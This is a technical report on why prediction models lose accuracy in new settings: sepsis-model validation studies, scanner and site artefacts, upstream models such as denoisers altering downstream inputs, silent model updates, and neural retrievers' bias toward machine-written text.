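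Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. This avoided a possible problem in the four-system study, where alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis cases. The team had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024, with an AUC of 0.89. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases and flagged 21 per cent of all visits, and 11 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

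Dutta and colleagues also applied two other standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. The AUC was 0.94 under one and 0.85 under the other, so the choice of definition alone can change the AUC by 0.09.

All these AUCs count each patient once, which makes the model look better than counting each score would. A patient who stays for weeks receives thousands of scores, and a single high score before the onset of sepsis counts as a success. Wong and colleagues also tested whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. By this measure, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis.

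### Why performance changes

#### Patient mix

The AUC depends on how much patients differ from one another. If nearly all of them are seriously ill, their scores lie close together and the model ranks them less accurately. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The original version showed the same tendency across hospitals, doing worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a 2023 study summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

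#### Marks left by scanners and sites

A model can learn to recognise where an image was taken instead of the disease it shows. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 per cent of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 per cent did. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because AUC is calculated from pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and many of these pairs contain a patient from each place. The network could usually rank those pairs correctly by giving the Mount Sinai patient the higher score. Ranking the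 patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two places. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to indicate left and right, but most other regions of the image could also be used to identify the source.

The researchers then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. Each new training set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When the two sites had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those sites but was 0.641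 on the Indiana images. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the fall there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.

A model built for a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two settings used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates.

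#### Inputs that record clinicians' suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. A model that uses these orders as inputs can score well by repeating the doctor's judgement, but its alert then comes too late to help. It will also behave differently at a hospital where doctors order the same tests earlier or later. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues in which that version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only scores from before treatment counted.

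The revised version seems to depend less on such inputs. At the four health systems, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Mass General Brigham, restricting the test to scores from before the orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the definition used to train the model. But restricting it to scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model loses no significant accuracy before clinicians recognise sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

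#### Data extraction and the passage of time

Developers usually build clinical models on research databases, which receive hospital records after a delay and further processing. In live use, the model reads a faster and less complete feed. Ötles, Oh and colleagues call this change infrastructure shift. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), they measured its effect separately from that of changes in patients and care over time. Their model estimates a patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection, in hospital. At the University of Michigan, records reached the research database after a day to a week, and the live feed in less than eight hours.

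On database records from 2019–20, the model had an AUC of 0.778. In live use in 2020–21, it had an AUC of 0.767. The researchers later extracted the 2020–21 data again, this time from the research database, and obtained 0.783. The two causes can then be separated by subtraction:

- Change over time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- Change of data source: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- Total loss: 0.011

By this measure, the model would have done slightly better in the new year if its data source had stayed the same. The total loss could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero.

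The Brier score, which is sensitive to calibration, gave the opposite result. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It rose from 0.163 to 0.186 with the change of year, then only from 0.186 to 0.189 with the change of source. The abstract's statement that infrastructure shift was the main cause of the gap is therefore true only of the AUC. All three scores are also poor for an infection that fewer than 1 per cent of patients caught, since a forecast of 0.7 per cent for everyone would have scored less than 0.01.

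For 77 per cent of the model's 8,070 inputs, the live feed and the database gave different values for the same patient on the same day at least once. For 20 per cent of inputs, the values differed in more than 1 per cent of cases. Differences in patients' medication history affected the model's performance most. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live medication history with the database version, the AUC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

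Changes over time can also be sudden. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts.

### How often and how far performance falls

The fall varies greatly from model to model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in their development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for patient mix raised the AUC in new data to 0.68, so about a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike. These patients came from clinical trials, whose participants tend to be more uniform than ordinary patients, so the fall at a typical hospital may be smaller.

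The review of Epic's tools found a much smaller difference for its unplanned readmission model, which had a pooled AUC of 0.70 against Epic's figure of 0.73. Performance does not always fall at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in only three of five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals, and MetroHealth's AUC of 0.92 for the revised sepsis model was higher than any Epic had reported.

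These figures describe the minority of models that anyone has tested elsewhere. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* (2020) could test only 24 of 131 published models for this complication of pregnancy. Many of the others were described too poorly or needed inputs that the available data lacked. A recent review, *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, examined seven models that predict the outcomes of peritonitis in dialysis patients. By its strict definition, only one had undergone external validation, and none had complete calibration figures. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity* also found few external validations in its field, mostly on small samples. The evidence is therefore weakest on calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues consider more vulnerable than discrimination to a change of place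 or time.

Published results probably also overstate the models' performance. Some journals require an external validation in the paper that introduces a model, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that this may lead researchers to report one favourable site. For commercial models, the evidence may not be public. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the 2021 Michigan team's complaint that performance documents are confidential and that no independent expert has reviewed them.

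### The dispute over external and local validation

Some researchers think a model should pass external validation before hospitals use it. The review of dialysis models requires an independent prospective test elsewhere, complete calibration figures and evidence that patients benefit, and it concludes that none of the seven models is ready for routine use. A requirement of this kind would at least have delayed the first Epic model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted before the Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation.

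Van Calster and colleagues argue that no clinical prediction model can be validated once and for all, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. A good result at one site describes the model's performance only at that site and time, and even good results at dozens of sites cannot guarantee that the model will work at the next. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that people wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

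A model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 when researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. From the spread of the results, they calculated that the AUC in a new group would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, and that the number of deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. These ranges are so wide that, even after 24 external validations, a hospital considering the model would still need to test it on its own patients.

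Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a local study before use and monitoring afterwards, but they still want external validation at many sites. Youssef and colleagues (2023) go further in their commentary *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test at intervals.

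The revised Epic model strengthens the case for local tests. Each hospital that trains it on local data in effect has a different model, so a result from Emory describes Emory's version. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how the model performs without local tuning. Studies across several sites are still the only way to find out what kinds of hospital a model suits. For example, no single hospital could have discovered that the revised version performs better where a larger share of sepsis cases begins before admission.

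Small hospitals may have too few cases and staff to do what Youssef and colleagues ask. A common rule of thumb, which Van Calster and colleagues cite, requires at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, usually those with the condition. Collecting 100 sepsis cases takes about 1,400 visits if 7 per cent of visits involve sepsis, as in Oregon, and about 11,000 if 0.9 per cent do, as at the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study.

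Those two hospitals are critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If the cases were split evenly, each hospital would need almost a year to collect 100 cases and almost two years to collect 200. Only 19 cases at the two hospitals met the strictest of the three definitions, and at that rate each would need nearly five years to collect 100. By then, a hospital's patients or record system may have changed. One of these hospitals would need about 20 years to collect 250,000 visits, the number the whole group used to train a model locally.

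Even with 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the ratio of actual to predicted cases would be uncertain by about 20 per cent. The confidence interval for the AUC was 0.86 to 0.92 with the 102 cases at the two small hospitals, and 0.745 to 0.885 with the 39 Indiana cases in Zech and colleagues' study. A hospital that wants separate figures for its emergency department and intensive care unit needs enough cases in each.

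The work also requires people who can match the model's inputs to local records, identify the true cases and check the results. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their database queries by reviewing 35 patient records. Large academic centres have staff for this, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without any validation of their own.

Small hospitals can pool their data with others, as the two at Mass General Brigham did, but pooled results can mislead them about false alarms. The AUC at these two hospitals was 0.89, the same as for the whole group. Their average precision, which summarises the share of flagged patients who have sepsis across all thresholds, was half the group's (0.12 against 0.24) because sepsis was rarer there. A hospital with very few cases can still count its alerts without any diagnoses. A sudden increase would be reason to investigate,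 although it might only mean that the patients are sicker.

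## How an upstream model changes downstream inputs

The inputs to a clinical model change when it moves to a hospital with different patients, scanners or record systems. They can also change while all of these stay the same, if the hospital installs a second model that processes the data first. For example, a radiology department may buy software that removes noise from CT scans, and its existing nodule detector will then receive the cleaned images. The software is upstream of the detector because its output is the detector's input.

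### The transformed distribution

Suppose that the original inputs x follow a distribution P and that an upstream model g turns each of them into g(x). The downstream component then receives a different distribution, P_g, which mathematicians call the pushforward of P under g. The probability that the component's input falls in some set A is

P_g(A) = P(g(x) ∈ A)

This is the probability that g turns an original input into a member of A. If the supplier tested the component on P, the switch to P_g is a distribution shift, even though the patients or speakers are the same. A format check will not detect the shift, because a denoised scan has as many pixels as the noisy one, and an enhanced recording has the same sampling rate as the original.

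An upstream model g can also change the relation between input and correct output. If g turns a scan with a small tumour and a scan without one into the same image, no downstream model can distinguish the two patients from that image. g can still help real downstream models, which are imperfect, by making unfamiliar inputs more like their training data. A perfect downstream model could never benefit from g, because it could calculate g(x) from x itself.

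An upstream model can harm a downstream component in four ways:

- Removed detail: g deletes something the component needs, such as a faint edge that looks like noise.
- Added artefacts: g introduces patterns that do not occur in unprocessed inputs.
- Narrowed variety: g makes different inputs more alike. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, give the example of a model that learns to separate cats from dogs. It may come to represent all dogs in the same way, which leaves a downstream model unable to identify breeds.
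- Errors correlated with the hard cases: g fails on the inputs that the component also finds difficult. Suppose that g damages 10 per cent of inputs and the component is weak on 10 per cent. If the two are independent, only 1 per cent of inputs have both problems, but if they coincide, 10 per cent do.

The same account applies when g is a language model and the downstream component reads its text.

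### Speech enhancement before speech recognition

Speech enhancement software removes background noise from recordings. Enhanced speech usually sounds better to people, but it often does little for automatic speech recognisers and sometimes makes them worse. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, looked for the reason by splitting the enhanced signal ŝ into three parts:

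ŝ = s_target + e_noise + e_artif

The first part, s_target, is the original speech. The second, e_noise, is the error that a mixture of the original speech and original noise could produce. The last, e_artif, is the artefact, the error that no such mixture could produce. When a recogniser is trained on noisy recordings, its training data contain many mixtures of speech and noise but rarely anything like the artefacts.

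The researchers had mixed the speech and noise themselves, so they could calculate each part of the signal and make it louder or quieter before passing the result to a recogniser. The recogniser did no better on the enhanced recordings than on the unprocessed ones. Reducing the artefacts greatly improved recognition, while changing the noise level had much less effect. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) extended the analysis to recordings with a second speaker and again found that artefacts did more harm than leftover noise or leftover speech from the second speaker.

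This result explains why a simple remedy called observation adding works. Engineers mix some of the original noisy recording back into the enhanced one. The original contains speech and noise but no artefacts, so artefacts make up a smaller share of the mix. The mix is noisier than the enhanced recording, but Iwamoto and colleagues' recogniser made fewer errors on it than on either the original or the enhanced recording. *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026) presents a learned form of the technique.

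Iwamoto and colleagues trained their recogniser on 30,000 simulated utterances. Newer recognisers are trained on far more speech (680,000 hours for OpenAI's Whisper), much of it noisy, and need enhancement less. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 500 mock medical consultations, both in the original version and with nine kinds and levels of added noise. They transcribed every recording with and without the denoiser MetricGAN+. Denoising increased the word error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points.

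| Recogniser | Error rate with loud hospital noise | Same recordings after denoising | Increase from denoising in the strongest hiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 34.9 points |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 11.9 points |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% | 46.6 points |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 14.8 points |

Denoising raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points even on the original recordings, which had no added noise. MetricGAN+ is trained to improve scores that estimate how good and intelligible speech sounds to people, and its training does not reward preserving what a recogniser needs. The study covers only one denoiser and artificially added noise, and it comes from EkaCare, which makes one of the four recognisers. It therefore does not show that all enhancement harms modern recognisers, although *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports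 harm from a different system, SAM-Audio, used in front of Whisper.

Enhancers that generate speech can make errors that are harder to notice. *ArtiFree* (2025) reports that diffusion-based enhancers produce plausible but wrong speech sounds at high noise levels. The output scores well on standard measures of sound quality, but a recogniser will transcribe the wrong word, and a downstream translation system would then translate that word.

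The damage can also fall mainly on speakers whom recognisers already transcribe less accurately. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) tested three enhancers on speech recorded inside noisy MRI scanners. All three raised four automatic quality scores, but their effects on recognition differed. After one of them, Whisper's error rate was 7.7 points higher for non-native English speakers than for native speakers, whereas the gap after conventional signal processing was 4.4 points. The gap also widened for two other recognisers. The groups were small, and the study gives no confidence intervals for these changes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

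An integrator may not know that there is an enhancer. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise and echo by default before an application receives the sound.

### AI-processed medical images

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and reconstruction software calculates the image from these measurements. Lower doses are safer for the patient but give noisier images, so manufacturers now sell reconstruction software that uses AI to reduce the noise.

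Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, tested how the reconstruction method affects a commercial lung nodule detector. They scanned a model of a human chest with artificial nodules at six dose settings and reconstructed each scan in four ways. The detector's stated requirements cover pixel count, slice thickness and spacing, adult patients, scans without contrast agent, and a type of image filter for lungs, but not dose or reconstruction method. At the lowest dose, the detector found none of the nodules with filtered back projection, the oldest method, but found 75 per cent of those in its target size range with AI reconstruction.

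The detector also produced no false alarms on the filtered back projection images, so its output was the same as for a healthy chest and gave no sign of this failure. Two radiologists, who knew where to look, could still see 62.5 per cent of all the nodules in those images. In at least some cases, the detector missed nodules because the noise prevented it from locating the lungs.

Less varied inputs were an advantage here. Across the six dose settings, the detection rate stayed between 75 and 85 per cent with AI reconstruction, but ranged from 0 to 85 per cent with filtered back projection. The improvement did not require AI, since two conventional methods that also reduce noise reached 71 and 73 per cent at the lowest dose.

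In other studies, AI processing made diagnostic models perform worse. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* describes two studies in which AI-reconstructed prostate images matched or exceeded the reference images on measures of image quality, but cancer-detection AI performed worse on them. *ProSAC-CT* (2026) used three classifiers to identify the body part shown in CT images. The classifiers did worse on images processed by several of the denoising methods tested than on the noisy originals. The paper's own method did best among the denoisers. That result needs independent confirmation, but the method's developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the classifiers did on unprocessed images.

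Removed detail is a likely cause. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) added artificial lesions to low-dose CT images and measured detectability, meaning how much images with and without a lesion differ relative to the noise. For lesions with a contrast of 160 Hounsfield units (the scale of brightness in CT), denoising lowered detectability in all 27 runs. There was little room for improvement, because detectability was 6.06 in the noisy images and only 6.18 in full-dose images. The effect depended on the lesion's contrast, so this result can't be generalized to all lesions.

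Loss of sharpness can reduce a detector's sensitivity more than noise does. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a nodule detector on 21 patients with 126 nodules. Simulating a quarter of the normal dose reduced its sensitivity by about 4 percentage points, while slices 5 millimetres thick reduced it by 19. The study made these changes with ordinary image processing, but the results suggest that a denoiser that blurs images could harm this detector's performance more than the noise it removes.

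Measures of image quality do not reliably reveal such losses. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study of CT scans for liver metastases in which AI-reconstructed images scored higher for quality than conventional ones but led to significantly fewer detections. The AI images came from lower-dose scans, so the dose may explain part of the loss.

The largest set of measurements is more reassuring. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added realistic noise to chest X-rays and removed data from brain MRI scans. They restored the images with three types of AI model, then passed them to diagnostic models trained only on the original images. As the noise increased, a standard measure of image quality fell by up to 26 per cent, but the average AUC for 12 findings on chest X-rays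 varied by only 1 per cent and the accuracy of tumour outlines on MRI by at most 3 per cent.

Effects were somewhat larger than the averages for difficult findings and for particular groups of patients. The AUC for lung lesions fell from 0.79 to 0.77, while the AUC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), an easier finding, stayed at 0.91 with one of the restoration models. Reconstruction significantly widened the gap in diagnostic accuracy between men and women in 8 of the 36 combinations of finding and restoration model, and significantly narrowed it in none. For age, 4 of the 12 significant changes were for the worse. Most changes were small compared with the diagnostic models' existing bias, but some reached about 5 percentage points.

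The averages probably stayed stable partly because Wohlrapp and colleagues trained the restoration models to reproduce images from the same collections that the diagnostic models had learned from, which should have kept the restored images close to the familiar ones. A hospital that buys the two products from different suppliers can't count on this similarity. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a detector validated on one manufacturer's AI reconstruction may lose sensitivity with a different algorithm, strength setting or software version. Training the detector on reconstructed images would help, but usually only the detector's supplier can do that.

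Even without AI processing, different machines can require different thresholds. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a breast cancer model flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three device types had its own threshold. If new reconstruction software changes images as much as a new device does, the hospital will have to set its thresholds again.

### Effects through treatment and other actions

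One model can change another's data without sending it anything. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this a hidden feedback loop and gives the example of two systems that share a web page. One chooses the products and the other chooses the reviews. An improvement in either changes what visitors click on, which affects the data the other learns from. The systems can also belong to different companies. For example, share-price models at rival investment firms influence each other through the trades they prompt.

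In a hospital, one model can affect another by changing how patients are treated. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20 per cent risk of death, or 40 deaths, in a group of 200 patients with early signs of kidney trouble. The hospital then installs a second model that warns of kidney injury, so doctors treat these patients sooner and only 20 die. The first model still predicts 40 deaths and now looks badly calibrated, although the only change is that patients are getting better care.

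Retraining the first model on the new records can make the problem worse, because the model learns that such patients have a 10 per cent risk, which is true only if they receive the early treatment. The risk would return to 20 per cent if a doctor delayed treatment because of the lower figure, or if a hospital adopted the retrained model without the kidney warnings.

The early treatment has shifted the input-output relation. To estimate the risk without that treatment, the hospital needs a record of which patients doctors treated because of a warning, and comparable patients whom they did not treat. For models that influence their own training data, Sculley and colleagues suggest using some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. In a hospital, either method could mean withholding warnings from some patients, which is hard to justify if the warnings save lives.

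### Why a better upstream model can harm the whole

Suppose that an upstream model is right in 80 of 100 cases and that the downstream component repairs 15 of its 20 errors. The system is then right in 95 cases. The supplier replaces the upstream model with one that is right in 90 cases, but its 10 errors are of an unfamiliar kind and the downstream component repairs only 2 of them. The system is now right in 92 cases. If a is the upstream accuracy and r is the share of upstream errors that the downstream component repairs, and if the component never spoils a correct answer, the accuracy of the system is

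a + (1 − a) r

In this invented example, r falls from 0.75 to 0.2. For the system to do as well as before, at least half of the new model's errors would have to be repairable. The upstream supplier can measure a, but r depends on a downstream component that the supplier may never have seen.

Retraining the downstream component on the new outputs might restore its ability to repair errors. Wu and colleagues show that even this is not always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as an upstream change that reduces the upstream model's own test loss but makes a downstream model worse even after retraining. They divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts, any of which can grow when the upstream model improves:

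- Upstream error: the new output contains less of the information that the downstream task needs.
- Approximation error: the information is there, but the downstream model is too simple to use it. A model that can only draw straight lines between classes may do worse if better upstream predictions make the true boundary more curved.
- Estimation error: the downstream model could use the information but has too few training examples to learn how.

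The experiment used a driving system with two cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, the sideways difference in an object's position between the two images, and the system divides a constant by the disparity to get the distance. Downstream models then locate cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. A small disparity error changes the estimated distance much more for distant objects. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and an error of one unit can put it at 10.3 metres. An object 50 metres away has a disparity of 8, and the same error can put it at 57 metres.

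Wu and colleagues trained one upstream model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second did better on the chosen test, average disparity error (1.21 against 1.28). It was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that. Most cars were farther away, and the average precision of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (out of 100) after retraining. Another detector lost a similar amount. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

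One detector's average precision on pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64 for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was better, but the detector's training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. An integrator who knew where the upstream model had become worse could have made this correction.

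Better upstream models can still help downstream. With perfect disparity values, the first car detector's precision was 68.06. But partial improvements are risky, because the upstream test may give weight to errors that matter little downstream.

A downstream model can also depend on how the errors of several upstream models combine. If two upstream models tend to err in opposite directions, the downstream model can learn to cancel the errors out. If one of the two is then corrected, the errors no longer cancel. Similarly, changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that repeatedly revised its own instructions. In one round it accepted seven changes that were each safe individually but together reversed the balance of its errors. It then recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes,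 and ten further rounds did not fix this.

### Silent updates and undeclared consumers

An integrator can prepare for a new upstream model only if someone announces it. A component that uses another team's or company's model over a network receives whatever version the supplier is running, through the same interface as before. Sculley and colleagues at Google warn that even correcting a model can cause harm. Suppose a patient risk score has always been twice the true risk, and a downstream system raises an alarm at a score of 40, when the true risk is 20 per cent. If the supplier corrects the score without announcing it, patients with a 20 per cent risk will score 20 and the alarm will not sound.

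A model's owners may also not know who uses its predictions. When the predictions are easy to access, or end up in files and logs, other teams start to use them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems undeclared consumers. The owners cannot warn these teams of a change or test how it affects their systems. Once the owners discover that such systems exist, they may hesitate to change the model, even to improve it.

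A common defence is version pinning, in which the integrator keeps using a fixed version of the upstream model until it has tested the next one. This prevents surprises from model updates, but the pinned version becomes outdated and keeps errors that the supplier has since corrected. Someone also has to maintain several versions at once. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, pinning lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available. Pinning also doesn't protect against changes in the original inputs or changes that reach a component through treatment.

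The other defence is a joint regression test. Before accepting any new version, the integrator runs the whole chain on a fixed set of cases and checks that the final results are no worse. In the invented example above, this test could reveal the fall from 95 to 92 per cent, while the upstream supplier's own test would show only the rise from 80 to 90. But the joint test needs enough cases with known answers. With 100 cases, a result of 95 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the fall could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 1.4 points.

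The number of tests can also grow quickly. Testing all seven changes to the fake-image detector at once would have revealed the damage, but finding the harmful combination could have required testing up to 128 versions. Wu and colleagues note that an upstream model may have hundreds or thousands of downstream dependencies, each of which would need its own test.

These tests cannot include undeclared consumers. Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to a model's outputs or requiring a strict service agreement, since either makes users identify themselves. They also criticise passing predictions on as bare numbers. They argue that in a robust system, a prediction should come with information about the model that produced it and how others should use the prediction.

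## Machine-generated text as input to components validated on human writing

Language models now write web pages, medical notes and product descriptions that other software reads. Developers validated much of that software on human writing, so machine text is a new input distribution for it. Machine text can differ from human writing in style and in content. A model that rewrites a passage may change only the wording, while a model that summarises a record also chooses which facts to repeat. Retraining can make a component less sensitive to style, but it helps less with content, because the component usually cannot detect that a statement is unsupported.

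### Source bias in retrieval

A retriever is a model that finds the documents most relevant to a query, for example in a search engine or a chatbot that answers from documents. A typical neural retriever turns the query q and each document d into vectors, h(q) and h(d), and ranks the documents by the inner product ⟨h(q), h(d)⟩. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that such models tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this source bias.

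Their test used two collections of human writing, one of 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and one of 109,739 Wikipedia texts. The language model Llama 2 rewrote every text. Because each rewrite has almost the same meaning as its original, the researchers treated it as relevant to the same queries.

Replacing a whole collection with machine rewrites did little harm to retrieval. The retriever Contriever put a relevant abstract first for 54.0 per cent of the science queries when all the abstracts were human-written, and for 55.7 per cent when all were machine-written. For the Wikipedia questions, the figures were 58.2 and 57.1 per cent.

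The preference appeared when both versions were in the same collection. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) repeated this test. The retriever ANCE put a relevant machine-written abstract first for 24.7 per cent of queries and a relevant human-written one first for 15.3 per cent. The total, 40 per cent, is about what ANCE achieved on the human-written or machine-written collection alone. People searching the mixed collection would therefore hardly have been worse off, but human authors would have lost readers. Searchers would also be worse off if the machine text were less reliable than the text it displaced, but the experiment could not measure this because it used faithful rewrites.

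Xion and Nejdl dispute that the preference is inherent in neural retrievers. All four retrievers in their replication had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and passages with relevance labels, so they also tested Contriever and three other retrievers without this training and after training on other data. The table shows how often Contriever ranked a relevant text of each kind first for the Wikipedia questions.

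| Contriever's training | Human-written text first | Machine-written text first |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human-written Wikipedia texts | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2's rewrites of those texts | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The other three retrievers also preferred human writing after training on the human-written Wikipedia texts. But training on the human-written science abstracts had mixed effects, so training on human writing does not guarantee a preference for it.

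Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, made a larger comparison, with 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They scored the mix of sources in the top five results from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written), weighting place i by 1/log₂(1 + i), so first place counts 1 and fifth place about 0.39.

The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels had negative scores in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, and 61 of them were statistically significant. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences. Huang and colleagues then took three retrievers that had never seen relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so its clear preference for human writing almost disappeared.

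After this training, the three retrievers had negative scores in 38 of 42 combinations. In some of these, the preference for machine text had been stronger before training. Contriever's score on one set of questions, for example, rose from −0.273 to −0.004. Relevance training seems to move retrievers towards a mostly moderate preference for machine text, whichever kind of text they preferred before.

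### How relevance labels favour machine text

Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They compared the MS MARCO passages that people had marked as relevant to some query with the rest of the collection, and found two differences. One was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a passage of n words w₁, …, wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

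where p is the probability the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The other difference was how specific the vocabulary is, measured by inverse document frequency. A word that occurs in df of N documents scores log(N / (1 + df)), so rare words score high.

The relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly more specific words than the rest. Machine-written passages differed from human-written ones in the same two ways.

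During training, a retriever learns to score relevant passages above others. Any property that separates the two groups helps it do so, even if the property has nothing to do with the query. The learned score is then approximately a sum of two parts:

s(q, d) ≈ score for meaning + score for surface features

A machine-written passage with the same meaning as a human-written one earns the same first part but a higher second part.

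Two experiments support this account. In the first, Huang and colleagues varied the passages used as irrelevant examples during training. When they used passages marked as relevant to other queries, the relevant and irrelevant examples had similar surface features, and the average score was −0.023. When they used passages from the rest of the collection, it was −0.109. Using passages relevant to other queries also produced a less accurate retriever and may have made the training task easier, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of surface features.

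The second experiment needed no retraining. The researchers calculated the average difference between the vectors of machine-written and human-written versions of the same passages, and scaled it to a vector n of length one. They then removed the part of every document vector v that lies in this direction:

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩ n

On five datasets, this reduced ANCE's average preference for machine text from 0.093 to 0.009. For the other four retrievers, between 48 and 67 per cent of the preference remained.

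Valentini (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, also found that retrievers learn preferences from labelled data and apply them regardless of relevance. Some of these preferences have little to do with who wrote the text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* reports that retrievers favour short documents, repeated names and literal matches with the query. When a document without the answer combined several of these features, retrievers chose the document with the answer in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

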